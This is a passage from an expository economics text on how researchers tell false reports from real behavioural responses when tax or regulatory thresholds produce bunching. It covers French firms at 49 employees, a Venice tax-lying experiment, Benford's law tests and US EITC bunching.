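| 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.156 | 0.036 | 0.144 |
| 2,000 | 0.157 | 0.247 | 0 | 0.385 |
| 3,000 | 0.335 | 0.378 | 0 | 0.908 |
| 4,000 | 0.390 | 0.454 | 0 | 1.516 |

Blomquist and colleagues judged by eye that the kink might still affect incomes outside the 2,000-dollar window but not outside the 4,000-dollar one. The estimate from Saez's method more than doubles from the narrower window to the wider one.

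### Can a pile at a kink reveal an elasticity?

The two right-hand columns come from a deeper objection by Blomquist and colleagues, who argue that the size of a pile at a kink cannot determine the elasticity, however good the data. A pile can be large because people respond strongly to the tax or because many people would have had incomes in that range anyway.

Suppose 80 extra reports appear at a kink where each further tonne above 25,000 earns 5 dollars instead of 10. The researcher needs to know how wide a stretch of plants they came from, which depends on how many plants would have been in that stretch without the kink:

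| Plants per 1,000 tonnes in the hidden stretch | Width of the stretch (tonnes) | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 400 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 800 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 1,600 | 0.13 |

We cannot tell from the data which row is right. Every plant above a kink has some reason to cut back, so plants from further up fill the places that the bunching plants left, and there is no hole to show where the bunching plants came from. Blomquist and colleagues prove a stronger result for the standard model of taxpayers, which is that for any elasticity above zero, some smooth distribution of preferences reproduces the observed incomes exactly. In their illustration, elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 all fit the same histogram.

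Saez's formula gives a single estimate by assuming that the density of preferences changes linearly across the hidden stretch. Chetty and colleagues' method assumes that a polynomial fitted elsewhere continues through it. Blomquist and colleagues call both extrapolation. They instead bound the elasticity by assuming only that the density in the hidden stretch lies between its values at the two edges. With the wider windows, even these bounds include almost any plausible elasticity.

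Saez and Kleven defended the straight line by arguing that any smooth density looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Blomquist and colleagues reply that the length of the stretch depends on the elasticity, so the defence assumes part of what the method is supposed to measure. This seems right if the histogram is the only evidence, but other studies can limit the range of plausible elasticities. If they make an elasticity above 1 implausible, a 16 per cent tax can have drawn people only from incomes up to roughly 16 per cent above the kink, and a researcher can judge whether the density is likely to bend much in that range.

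Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, accept the problem and offer estimators that show how the estimate changes with the assumptions. They applied these to self-employed Americans who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners. The estimates were robust to the choice of assumption for unmarried taxpayers but not for married ones.

Notches give researchers more information, because the number of people left in the dominated range measures inertia separately from elasticity. But as Waseem acknowledges, his method also assumes that inertia is about equally common throughout the affected range, which is a considerably stronger assumption than smoothness. Blomquist and colleagues add that the pile at a notch is, by itself, no more informative about the elasticity than the pile at a kink.

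The dispute is much less damaging to the claim that people respond at all. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) describes bunching as compelling evidence of some response, provided that the distribution would have been smooth without the threshold. That condition can fail. If a popular boiler emits 24,500 tonnes at full load, the bin below 25,000 will be crowded with or without a rule.

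A histogram from a time or place without the threshold is a good check on whether the threshold causes the excess. Waseem had such a histogram for Pakistan's minimum tax, under which a company owed the higher of 35 per cent of its profits and 0.5 per cent of its turnover. The two were equal when profits were 1.43 per cent of turnover, and companies clustered there. In 2008 the government suspended the minimum tax and the cluster disappeared. In 2010 it doubled the turnover rate and the cluster moved to 2.86 per cent. It is hard to think of anything except the tax that would make companies' reported profits follow the threshold in this way.

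### One histogram, several causes

Even with a perfect counterfactual, the 80 extra reports could come from different kinds of response. If each of the 80 plants moved from the middle of its bin above the line to the middle of the bin below the line, together they would have lowered their reported emissions by 130,000 tonnes.

If all 80 ran fewer hours, total emissions fell by 130,000 tonnes. If they instead postponed production for a few weeks or left fuel purchases out of their records, total emissions did not change.

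The bins hold 180, 60, 70 and 90 reports in every case. The excess mass, its standard error and the density test result are also the same, because they depend only on where the reported numbers fall.

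## Tests that use a second measurement

An independent measurement of the same quantity can separate some false reports from real changes in behaviour. In the invented industry, 180 plants report between 24,000 and 24,999 tonnes, where about 100 would without the duty. Suppose an inspector with perfect instruments measures every plant's emissions for the year and finds that 48 of the 180 emitted 25,000 tonnes or more. If nobody else misreported, false reports make up 48 of the 80 excess reports, or 60 per cent.

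If the 48 came from the bins above the line in the same proportions as the whole excess, the inspector's own histogram would look like this:

| Emissions (tonnes) | Plants by reported emissions | Plants by measured emissions | Expected without the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 to 24,999 | 180 | 132 | 100 |
| 25,000 to 25,999 | 60 | 84 | 100 |
| 26,000 to 26,999 | 70 | 88 | 100 |
| 27,000 to 27,999 | 90 | 96 | 100 |

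The measured column still has 32 more plants than expected below the line and 32 fewer above it. Those 32 plants did emit less that year, though some may only have postponed production, and the inspector would have to measure again in January to find out. Of the 130,000 tonnes missing from the reports, 78,000 were in fact emitted.

Some operators understate their emissions even far from the threshold, through bad record-keeping or for reasons unrelated to this rule, so assuming that nobody else misreports can overstate the threshold's share. If the inspector finds that 5 of the 100 reports in each ordinary bin belong in a higher one, then about 5 of the 48 false reports would have occurred without the duty, and the threshold's share falls to 43 out of 80, or 54 per cent. Counting plants also hides mixed cases. A plant that cut its emissions from 27,500 to 25,500 tonnes and then reported 24,500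 counts as one false report, although two-thirds of its reported drop was real.

### When the second reading is noisy

Random measurement errors can make honest operators appear to have misreported. Suppose all 80 plants cut their emissions and reported them accurately, but the inspector's method puts only half of the plants in the right bin, a quarter one bin too high and a quarter one bin too low.

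| Emissions (tonnes) | True and reported | Noisy second reading (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 to 23,999 | 100 | 120 |
| 24,000 to 24,999 | 180 | 130 |
| 25,000 to 25,999 | 60 | 92.5 |
| 26,000 to 26,999 | 70 | 72.5 |
| 27,000 to 27,999 | 90 | 87.5 |

The pile has shrunk and the hole has partly filled in. The inspector now finds 45 of the 180 plants above the cutoff and concludes that 56 per cent of the excess is false, when none of it is. Larger errors can make the pile disappear. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) simulated companies that stop growing just short of a size threshold. The pile was still visible with a typical measurement error of about 15 per cent, but almost impossible to see with an error of about 50 per cent.

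Sorting the plants by the second reading makes this worse. Of the 92.5 plants that the inspector measured at between 25,000 and 25,999 tonnes, 45 (49 per cent) reported a lower bin. Far from the cutoff, the figure would be 25 per cent. A graph of the share of plants that appear to under-report against measured emissions would therefore jump at the threshold even if no plant lied.

### Averaging the second reading

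A more reliable test groups the plants by what they reported and averages the second readings within each group. Errors that are as often too high as too low then cancel out.

| Reported emissions (tonnes) | Average second reading if all reports are true | Average second reading if 48 of the 180 are false |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 to 23,999 | 23,500 | 23,500 |
| 24,000 to 24,999 | 24,500 | 24,930 |
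| 25,000 to 25,999 | 25,500 | 25,500 |

If the reports are true, the averages climb in even steps. If 48 are false, the average just below the cutoff is about 430 tonnes too high, and multiplying that excess by 180 plants recovers the hidden 78,000 tonnes. Random error of the size assumed above would move an average of 180 readings by only about 50 tonnes. An instrument that reads 5 per cent high everywhere would not matter much either, because it would raise all the averages without creating a jump.

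The test is less informative about how many operators lied, since 48 plants hiding 1,625 tonnes each produce the same jump as 78 plants hiding 1,000 tonnes each. It also assumes that the gap between the second reading and the true value changes smoothly across the cutoff. *Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025) includes a graph of this kind for American plants, which plots actual emissions against the potential emissions stated in their permits.

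### What each kind of second reading assumes

The inspector could be an auditor who checks only some of the reports. If the auditor picks 45 of the 180 at random and finds 12 above the cutoff, the best estimate for the whole bin is again 48, but sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 28 to 68, or 35 to 85 per cent of the excess. The sample must be random because ordinary audits go to suspicious cases and so exaggerate how common false reports are. This is why the Danish tax experiment, which used random audits, is so useful. Even a random audit tends to give a minimum estimate, because any lie the auditor misses counts as an honest report.

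A third-party report is cheaper, because someone else already has the data. A gas company could tell the regulator how much gas it sold to each plant. This works if the gas company has no reason to help its customer and its figure covers the same activity and period as the plant's report. A plant that also burns oil from another supplier would look cleaner than it is. With wages, the employer and the worker may both gain by leaving part of the pay off the books, in which case the employer's report matches the worker's false one.

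An independent instrument, such as a sensor in the chimney, means researchers don't have to trust anyone's records. It has to cover every chimney that the rule counts, stay calibrated and be inaccessible to the operator. When a regulator replaces self-reported readings with automatic monitors, as China did for city air, researchers can also compare the reports from before and after the change.

Where none of these exists, researchers often use an input such as materials, energy or payroll. Tax researchers have done this with Spanish firm data. A firm that hides a tenth of its sales still buys the materials for those goods, so its purchases look too large for its reported size. The test assumes that firms on either side of the cutoff need about the same amount of the input per unit of output, which may not be true of firms that really cut back.

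Suppose each plant's payroll is normally 100 dollars per tonne emitted, so plants at 24,500 tonnes have an average payroll of 2.45 million dollars. All 80 bunching plants then shut a furnace for a few weeks, which lowers their emissions, but keep all their workers. Their payrolls still match the 25,500 to 27,500 tonnes they would otherwise have emitted. Average payroll in the bin rises to about 2.52 million dollars, the same as if all 80 had underreported their emissions.

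Many French labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen report that firms approaching that size invest more in equipment, lengthen working hours and hire more skilled staff, which lets them grow without adding people. Machinery or payroll per employee could therefore jump at 49 employees even if every firm counted its staff correctly. Aghion and colleagues also find that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below the threshold.

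The best input for the test is one that a real cut would have to reduce. Fuel is a good choice for carbon dioxide, because a plant that burns less gas buys less gas. Comparing several inputs also helps. A plant with high payroll has probably cut its emissions if its fuel purchases are low, but probably has not if they are high.

### French companies at 49 employees

From 2000 to 2015, a French company that reached 50 employees had to hold elections for a works council (a staff body with its own budget and paid time for its members), set up a health and safety committee and share profits with its workers. Far more companies declared 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns.

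Garicano and colleagues took this pile-up as evidence that companies really stay small. They used tax returns from 1995 to 2007, and their main estimates cover manufacturing firms in 2000. Company sizes normally follow a power law, so the number of firms falls along a straight line when size and number are both plotted on logarithmic scales. In the French data the line bulges just below 50 employees, dips just above it and then continues at a lower level. From the size of this drop they calculated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour and reduced French output by about 3.4 per cent, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. They also found that 12 per cent of firms with exactly 49 employees stayed at that size for two years running, against 4 per cent of firms with 47. They doubted that misreporting could explain much of this, because the authorities and the unions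 know that firms have an incentive to under-report, and employers who lie risk heavy fines and prison.

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, checked firms' declared sizes against the social security records that French employers file for every employee, which give the dates each job began and ended. These are not strictly third-party reports, since employers file them, but they go to a different agency for a different purpose. Payroll software generates them automatically, workers' pensions depend on them, and errors carry fines. The researchers used the records to recalculate the figure that the tax form asks for, the average number of employees on the last day of each quarter. The spike at 49 disappears in the recalculated figures.

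The two sources disagree even where firms have no reason to cheat. Only 10 to 20 per cent of firms declared exactly the rebuilt number of employees, although three-quarters were within three employees of it. The change at the threshold is what suggests cheating. The share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent as the rebuilt size reached 50. The share that declared exactly one too few jumped at 50, the share that declared two too few jumped at 51, and so on. These jumps got smaller but were still visible more than 20 employees above the threshold.

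By itself, the rise from 50 to 70 per cent could result from the trap described above, because it comes from sorting firms by the second measurement. Askenazy and colleagues therefore considered whether the declared sizes might be accurate and the rebuilt ones noisy. When they grouped firms by declared size, the average gap between the two figures jumped at 49, which random error would not produce. Random error should also have given some firms that honestly declared 49 employees a rebuilt size of 48, creating a matching spike of firms that appear to declare one employee too many, but the researchers found no such spike.

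If the rebuilt headcount is right, almost all of the bunching just under 50 employees comes from false reporting. Firms declaring just under 50 were two to three times as likely as others to declare no change in size from one year to the next, but the rebuilt figures show no such pattern. False reporting would explain the difference, because a manager who is not counting honestly can write 49 again the next year.

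A company risks little by giving a false headcount on its tax form. The figure does not normally affect the tax due, so inspectors ignore it. France's national statistics office considered it so unreliable that from 2008 it replaced it, where possible, with data from other sources. Labour laws instead count full-time equivalents, in which two half-time workers make one, and nobody outside the company has the contracts needed to calculate this number. But the declared headcount becomes public when a company files its accounts. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* that a union looking for companies that ought to have a works council has only this public figure to go on.

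Works councils seem to follow the declared size. The share of companies with a council, or with an attempt to elect one, rises from about 25 to about 60 per cent when the declared size reaches 50, but does not jump when the rebuilt full-time equivalent reaches 50. Even in companies with about 70 full-time equivalents, more than half had filed no election report.

Proving a company's legal size can take years. In one case, a company had no profit-sharing plan for 2005 because it claimed to have fewer than 50 employees. The employees' auditor counted 50.31 in November 2004, and the employer's auditor counted 49.98. The supreme civil court sided with the employees in 2017.

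Aghion and colleagues have replied to this work, and Van Reenen is an author of both the reply and the original estimate. They object that up to 18 per cent of the hours in the social security records are imputed, that before 2018 the records left out agency workers, who count under the labour laws, and that the resulting errors could hide a real pile-up. These are fair criticisms of the full-time-equivalent figure, which depends on hours. They weaken the rebuilt headcount much less, because it depends on job start and end dates and the tax form also leaves out agency workers.

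The criticisms don't rule out a more innocent explanation. A company might really keep its full-time equivalents at 49, as the labour laws allow, and then copy that number onto the tax form, where a company with many part-time workers should report a larger one. Its declared size would be wrong, but it would not be evading the labour laws. The rebuilt full-time equivalents show no pile at 49, which counts against this explanation, but they are also the figure most affected by the errors in hours. The works-council result doesn't settle the matter either, because councils would also become more common at a declared size of 50 if declared size were a reliable guide to legal size. Aghion and colleagues cite the result in support of the tax data.

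They also argue that the exact spike at 49 does not affect the cost estimates, because those estimates rely mainly on the lower line further above the threshold. In a later extension of the model, companies could under-declare at the risk of a fine. The estimation method still worked, and only the meaning of the fixed cost of the rules, which was already tiny, changed.

The main disagreement is therefore about the lower line above 50, where the two sides read the social security records differently. Garicano and colleagues see a weaker drop at 50 in those records and get similar cost estimates from them. Askenazy and colleagues see no lasting drop. Their other evidence also suggests a smaller cost, since companies declaring 49 employees went on to hire about as many people as those declaring 50 or more. They found profits about 1,100 euros per employee lower above the declared threshold,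 but attributed most of the difference to money that went to workers through profit-sharing and works councils.

Labour inspectors could largely settle whether companies misreport their size or really stay below the threshold by counting the staff at a random sample of those that declare 49 employees. Askenazy and colleagues went through thousands of pages of the inspectorate's reports and found no evidence that it checks company size.

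## Tests that use only the reported numbers

Without an inspector or a second set of records, researchers have only the reported numbers. They cannot tell false reports from real changes in behaviour by the size of the cluster just below a cutoff, but other features of the reports sometimes offer clues. Each test based on these features depends on an assumption about how honest and dishonest people behave.

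### How close to the line the reports fall

An operator who cuts production has to leave a margin for changes in orders and weather. If these typically move a plant's total by 600 tonnes either way, the operator has to plan for about 24,000 tonnes to keep the chance of crossing the 25,000-tonne threshold at 5 per cent. An operator who falsifies the report can wait for the last fuel bill and then write 24,990. Real cuts should therefore produce a broad hump in the reported totals below the threshold, while false reports should produce a spike just under it.

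Treating a spike just below a threshold as evidence of misreporting assumes that honest people cannot control the quantity precisely, but some can. A company can decide not to hire a fiftieth employee, and a plant with a live meter can shut a furnace on 28 December to stay under an annual limit. People who misreport can also make the spike less visible by choosing less suspicious numbers, such as 24,300 instead of 24,990 when the threshold is 25,000.

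### Where the missing reports came from

In the earlier invented case, entities that could not lie moved down from up to 3 units above the cutoff, and liars from up to 6. A hole that extends further above the cutoff than real cuts could justify is therefore a sign of false reports. To use this test, a researcher has to know how much cutting costs, which outsiders rarely do. For example, a plant that can switch cheaply from oil to gas may honestly come down a long way.

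The test also assumes, as the usual bunching estimator does, that everyone bunched at the threshold came from above it. The laboratory experiment by Bernasconi and colleagues provides a check on this assumption because the computer recorded both what people earned and what they declared.

### The Venice experiment

The subjects were 510 students at Ca' Foscari University of Venice. In each round they had two minutes to drag up to 48 on-screen sliders to their midpoints, earning one euro for each. After two practice rounds they played ten more, and the experimenters paid each student the after-tax income from one of those ten, drawn at random, plus three euros for turning up.

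Two of the four groups faced a flat 40 per cent tax. The other two faced a notch, with a 10 per cent tax on incomes up to 10 euros and a 40 per cent tax on the whole of any higher income. Under the notch, a student who reported honestly kept 9 euros after 10 sliders, 6.60 after 11, and 9 again only after 15. Under each tax, only one of the two groups could declare less than it had earned, at the audit risk and fine given earlier.

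Average effort was similar in all four groups, at between 15.8 and 16.8 sliders, but the notch changed where students stopped. When nobody could lie, students stopped at exactly 10 sliders in 24 per cent of rounds under the notch and 3 per cent under the flat tax. The share of rounds that ended between 11 and 15 sliders was 13 per cent under the notch and 30 per cent under the flat tax, so the students who bunched at 10 would otherwise have completed more, as the standard method assumes. The spike at 10 was sharp even though no reports were false, because the screen showed students their running income and tax rate.

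When students could lie, they stopped at 10 sliders in only 10 per cent of rounds under the notch, yet they declared exactly 10 euros in 24 per cent. Bernasconi and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how the notch changed the combinations of earning and declaring:

| Earned and declared (euros) | Flat tax (% of choices) | Notch (% of choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Earned under 10, declared all | 3 | 3 |
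| Earned under 10, declared less | 7 | 3 |
| Earned 10, declared all | 1 | 7 |
| Earned 10, declared less | 2 | 3 |
| Earned over 10, declared all | 15 | 18 |
| Earned over 10, declared under 10 | 43 | 26 |
| Earned over 10, declared exactly 10 | 5 | 14 |
| Earned over 10, declared over 10 but not all | 25 | 26 |

The share of declarations at 10 euros rose by about 16 percentage points. Students who really earned 10 euros account for 43 per cent of that rise, and students who earned more but declared 10 account for the other 57 per cent.

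Those extra declarations of 10 were false, but they seem to have been closer to the truth than what the students would have declared without the notch. The share of students who earned more than 10 and declared less than 10 fell by 17 points, the largest fall of any group. The share who declared more than 10 did not fall, so Bernasconi and colleagues conclude that the students who falsely declared 10 would otherwise have declared less. On average, students hid 39 per cent of their income under the notch and 49 per cent under the flat tax. The share who declared nothing stayed at about 24 per cent.

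The incentives explain why declarations rose to 10 euros but no further. For a student who had earned 16 euros, declaring 10 instead of 5 cost an expected 1.60 euros under the flat tax and 40 cents under the notch. Declaring 11 instead of 10 under the notch would have cost a further 2.72 euros.

Because each student faced only one tax, the experiment shows only net differences between groups, not individual moves. Some students could have dropped from above 10 to exactly 10 while others rose above 10. But the notch gives nobody an obvious reason to start declaring more than 10, so the paper's interpretation is probably right.

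### Did everyone come from above?

Part of the answer depends on the tax people would otherwise have faced. Kleven and Waseem compare a notch with a world where everyone faces the low rate, so nobody has a reason to move up, whereas Bernasconi and colleagues compare it with a world where everyone faces the high rate, so the notch is a tax cut for people who declare little. No group in Venice faced a flat 10 per cent tax, so the experiment does not directly test Kleven and Waseem's comparison.

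When a government adds a low-rate scheme for small businesses to an existing tax, and a researcher uses the histogram from before the change as the counterfactual, some of the missing mass may lie below the threshold. A researcher who looked for it only above the threshold, and widened the window until the shortfall matched the excess, would overstate how far people had lowered their reported figures.

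The experiment also complicates Kleven and Waseem's correction for inertia, which uses the people left in the dominated range. When lying was impossible, students learned to avoid that range, and its share of choices fell from 16 per cent in the earlier rounds to 7 per cent in the last three. When lying was possible, even fully honest students made 27 per cent of their choices there, and still 19 per cent in the last three rounds. Bernasconi and colleagues suggest that making two decisions is harder than making one, or that some students tried to earn their way past the range with lying as a fallback. People who can lie may therefore look more inert than people who cannot.

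A student experiment cannot show how real taxpayers divide between cutting their activity and misreporting it. The students earned 13.50 euros on average, had no accountant and could not move income into another year, and audits always detected lying. Bernasconi and colleagues cite earlier research in which higher stakes and other kinds of subjects gave similar results, which is some reason to trust the direction of the responses. There is less reason to trust the 43 to 57 split, because it depends on the tax rates, the audit risk and a threshold that the experimenters set at a level most students could reach. The experiment also left out the simpler bookkeeping that real schemes often allow small businesses, which makes lying easier.

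### Comparing groups that can and cannot lie

If reports pile up near a threshold only among people who can misreport, this suggests that the pile is false. The inference assumes that those who can misreport and those who cannot differ in no other relevant way. Tax researchers use this test when they compare the self-employed with employees. A regulator could similarly compare plants that calculate their emissions from fuel records with plants that have sealed meters in their chimneys.

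The Venice experiment shows that a test using only the reported numbers can fail even when people are randomly assigned to groups. With the notch in place, 24 per cent of reported incomes were exactly 10 euros, both in the group that could lie and in the group that could not. In the group that could lie, false reports had replaced some of the real cuts in income, but a researcher who saw only the reports would find no difference between the groups and might conclude that nobody lied.

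Groups can also bunch differently when neither can lie. Among students who faced the notch and had to declare everything, women were 14 percentage points more likely than men to bunch. Under the flat tax, women set about 15 sliders on average and men almost 18, so women were more likely to end up in the dominated range and had more reason to stop at 10. Similarly, plants with sealed meters may be larger than other plants or burn different fuels, which could make it easier or harder for them to stay below a threshold.

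### When the cutoff or the measurement changes

If reports cluster at a cutoff and the cluster moves when the government moves the cutoff, as in the Pakistani minimum tax, the cutoff almost certainly causes the cluster. The move is much weaker evidence of whether the reports are true. If the cutoff rises from 25,000 to 30,000 tonnes, a plant that had cut its emissions from 27,000 can return to 27,000. A plant that had emitted 27,000 all along but reported less can now report the true figure, so both plants report the same number.

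The speed at which a reported figure rises can help a little in distinguishing manipulation from real change. A false figure can rise in the next report, whereas a plant that scrapped a furnace needs time to replace it. But a plant that only cut its hours can restore them at once, and a plant that lied may raise its figure slowly to avoid explaining a sudden jump.

A change announced after the year has ended gives a stronger test. If the government announces in February that a new cutoff applies to last year's emissions, operators can no longer change what they emitted. Any pile of reports at the new cutoff must come from false reporting or from lawful choices made in preparing the reports, such as the estimation method. The test works only if nobody expected the change.

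Better measurement, such as China's automatic air monitors, should remove false reports and leave real cuts in place. In the invented industry, sealed meters on every plant would reveal all 48 false reports only if the plants did not react to the meters. If 10 of the 48 plants that had reported falsely started cutting their emissions instead, the researcher would count only 38 reports as false.

A new instrument may also give different readings from the old method. If the meters read 3 per cent higher than the fuel calculations, an honest report of 24,500 becomes 25,235 and crosses the threshold. Researchers can check for this by seeing whether reports far from the cutoff also rose by 3 per cent.

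Timing can be informative even without a threshold. Gipper, Sampson and Shi compared companies that went through a climate controversy with companies that did not. They found little sign of underreported emissions before the controversy and more afterwards. Underreporting also tended to replace real reductions in their study, much as lying replaced real cuts among the students.

### Round numbers

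A total calculated from fuel bills seldom ends in 00. Among 180 five-digit totals, about two should do so by chance. If 40 do, people probably estimated or invented some of them. Counting round totals does not distinguish invented figures from honest estimates, and a plant with incomplete records may be allowed to estimate.

Reported figures also cluster just below round numbers where no rule applies. Myllymäki, Pham and Sihvonen (2026), in *Global variation in GHG emissions disclosure quality*, collected 23,000 yearly greenhouse-gas figures published by 10,448 companies in 42 countries for 2020 to 2024. For emissions from companies' own operations, 2,372 figures fell within 2.5 per cent below a round number, such as 10,000 or 300,000 tonnes, and 2,087 fell within 2.5 per cent above one, a difference of 14 per cent. A smooth distribution with many small values and few large ones would put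 only about 2.5 per cent more figures in the lower band, so most of the difference is unexplained. When a legal cutoff is a round number, a modest excess of figures just below it may therefore have nothing to do with the law.

Last year's figure can also act as a threshold, because companies like to announce a reduction. In the countries with the strongest institutions and the most concern about climate, 4.2 per cent of companies' reported figures for their own emissions were less than 2 per cent below the previous year's, compared with 2.1 per cent in the countries with the weakest. The density of reported changes also jumped at zero in the first group. Myllymäki and colleagues suspect that companies under pressure adjust their figures, but acknowledge that small reductions may be genuine. Companies in the first group are also more likely to have emission targets, which could lead them either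 to adjust their figures or to make real reductions.

### Benford's law

In many large collections of numbers, more figures start with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law gives the share that starts with digit d as

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which is 30.1 per cent for 1, 17.6 per cent for 2 and 4.6 per cent for 9. The pattern arises in quantities that grow by multiplication. Something that grows 10 per cent a year takes over seven years to get from 1,000 to 2,000 but little more than one to get from 9,000 to 10,000. People who make up figures tend to spread the first digits more evenly. According to Cerqueti and Ventura (2026), in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores*, Varian suggested in 1972 that this could expose invented data.

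A test based on Benford's law needs many numbers that span several orders of magnitude and have no built-in minimum or maximum, so it can't be used on just the reports right around a cutoff. In the invented industry, for example, every report between 24,000 and 24,999 tonnes starts with 2, whether it is true or false.

Cerqueti and Ventura use the percentages from Benford's law but ignore the digits. They divide the reports on each side of the cutoff into nine groups that hold 30.1 per cent, 17.6 per cent and so on, starting from the cutoff, and compare how far the groups extend. In a simplified version with an invented histogram covering 5,000 tonnes on each side, the nearest 30.1 per cent of reports reach about 970 tonnes below the cutoff and about 1,950 tonnes above it. Without the duty, both distances would be about 1,500 tonnes. Unequal distances can reveal a pile of reports just below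 the cutoff, but real cuts would produce the same result as false reports. A distribution that slopes steeply through the cutoff also gives unequal distances, even without a rule.

### What the digits say about 23,000 emissions figures

Myllymäki and colleagues applied the ordinary digit test to the companies in their sample, whose emissions range from a few tonnes to many millions. The fit was close across the whole sample. Among the figures for companies' own emissions, 29.7 per cent started with 1 and 4.2 per cent with 9.

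The study then compared three groups of countries, from weak to strong institutions. Because larger samples fit the law better, the researchers drew 300 figures at random from each group, measured the fit and repeated this 1,000 times. They measured fit by the mean absolute deviation, which is the average gap between the observed and predicted shares of the nine digits. It was about 0.014 in every group. Under a widely used scale, a first-digit deviation above 0.012 means that the data do not fit the law, and the researchers concluded that all three groups deviate substantially.

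The deviation looks like an effect of sample size. Cano-Rodríguez (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, simulated data in which 99 per cent of the numbers followed the law and measured the same average gap. The figures below for samples of 300 and 23,000 are scaled from his results, using the fact that the gap due to chance shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

| Numbers in the sample | Gap that chance alone produces | Gap in the emissions figures |
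|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0235 | |
| 300 | 0.0136 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.0074 | |
| 23,000 | 0.0015 | 0.002 |

The average clean sample of 300 would therefore fail the 0.012 standard. *Severe testing of Benford's law* (2022) explains that Drake and Nigrini based that scale on experience with many data sets. The scale makes no allowance for sample size. Drawing equal samples made the three groups comparable, so the finding that they hardly differ stands. But the first digits give little evidence that companies in any group manipulated their figures.

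The tests can just as easily miss a real problem. Cano-Rodríguez calculates that in a sample of 100, the usual tests would be expected to detect a problem only once about 40 per cent of the numbers came from a source with evenly spread first digits. A regulator with 80 suspicious reports could therefore learn very little from them.

Even a real irregularity would not prove intent. In the strong-institution countries, companies with outside assurance of their sustainability reports had a slightly larger gap for their own emissions, 0.016 against 0.014. It seems unlikely that assurance made companies misreport more. Myllymäki and colleagues point out that these companies may be under more pressure, but are also larger and more complex, which makes their emissions harder to calculate. Honest mistakes are probably common. E&E News' *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions* describes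 an analysis of reports by 724 large American companies between 2010 and 2024, which found that they routinely revise earlier estimates, usually upward. An upward revision may correct a deliberate understatement or add a source that the company had overlooked.

Misreported figures can still follow Benford's law. The law holds whatever the unit of measurement, so multiplying every figure by the same number leaves the pattern of first digits intact. If every company left out a fifth of its emissions, the first digits would still look normal.

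## Income reports at tax kinks and notches

Researchers have better evidence on whether reports near a threshold are true for income tax than for most fields, because employers, banks and clients send tax authorities many of the figures that taxpayers report, and some authorities audit people at random. At one American kink, most of the sharp bunching in reported income seems to come from false reports. At two Danish kinks, most of the bunching remained after a thorough audit.

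### A credit that rewards higher reports

The Earned Income Tax Credit is a US payment to low earners through the tax system, and 27.4 million filers received it in 2010. A parent of two got 40 cents for each dollar earned, up to a maximum credit of 5,036 dollars (Chetty, Friedman and Saez, 2012, *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods to Uncover the Impacts*). The credit stopped growing at earnings of about 12,600 dollars, which is the first kink. It then stayed level over a range of earnings before shrinking by 21 cents for each further dollar.

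Saez found clear bunching at this first kink among the self-employed, but not among employees, who faced the same credit. He showed that a simple model of tax evasion could account for the difference.

The false reports here overstate income, unlike those of a plant that wants to look small. A parent of two who earned 6,000 dollars in wages can raise their tax credit by about 2,640 dollars by inventing 6,600 dollars of income from cleaning houses. Social security and health insurance taxes on the invented income come to about 930 dollars, so the parent gains roughly 1,700 dollars. The parent stops at the kink, where the credit stops rising, because more invented income would only add to the tax bill. Inventing wages is harder because the employer sends the tax authority its own record of them.

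The self-employed can also choose their hours more freely than employees, so the difference between the groups does not by itself prove that anyone lied. Kuka (2014), in *EITC and the Self-employed*, tried to separate the two explanations by comparing data sets in which people had different incentives to misreport. She concluded that the bunching came mainly from false reports, and that the self-employed changed their actual work about as much as employees did. Chetty, Friedman and Saez reached the same view using audits of 2001 tax returns, comparing the incomes people reported around the kink with the incomes auditors detected, separately for the self-employed and employees.

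Bunching varied greatly by place. In Chicago in 2008, 6.5 per cent of people claiming the credit were self-employed and reported exactly the income that gave the largest refund, against 0.6 per cent in Rapid City, South Dakota. People who moved to an area with a lot of bunching began to report incomes closer to that point, while those who moved away from such an area continued to bunch. Chetty and colleagues took this as a sign that people learn about the kink from those around them and remember it after they leave.

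They then used the false reports to find real changes in earnings. Wages show no visible pile at the kink, because few employees can set their yearly earnings to the dollar. But in areas where many of the self-employed bunched, and people presumably knew how the credit worked, wages were somewhat more concentrated around the range that earns the maximum credit. Wages in the two kinds of area moved closely together until people had a first child, which made them eligible for a much larger credit, and then the gap widened. The researchers estimated that changes in earnings raised total refunds by about 5 per cent, and that three-quarters of this increase came from people who changed how much they earned rather than from people who started or stopped working.

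The estimate depends on the assumption that people in areas with almost no bunching behave as if the credit did not affect their reward for earning more. If they knew a little about the credit, the true effect is larger than the estimate. Either way, the sharp bunching at this kink comes mostly from false reports, and the real response is too spread out for a bunching estimator to detect.

### Reports that change after the work is done

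*Bunching to Maximize Tax Credits* (Mortenson and Whitten, 2020) reports that the number of people bunching at American income tax kinks rose from 134,300 in 1996 to 866,600 in 2014. Nearly all of them were at kinks that maximise a tax credit, and about two-thirds were at the single point that gave them the largest refund. Some stayed at that point in consecutive years even though it had moved to a different kink, which would be hard to do by adjusting their working hours.

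The number of Americans who report any self-employment income to the tax authority rose sharply between 2000 and 2014, while household surveys showed no increase. Some observers thought the surveys were missing a boom in app-based work. *New Gig Work or Changes in Reporting?* (Garin, Jackson and Koustas, 2022) tested this using births around New Year. A first child born on 31 December counts towards the parents' tax credit for that whole year, while a child born a few days later does not. Both groups of parents have already done the year's work by then, so any difference in what they declare for that year must come from reporting.

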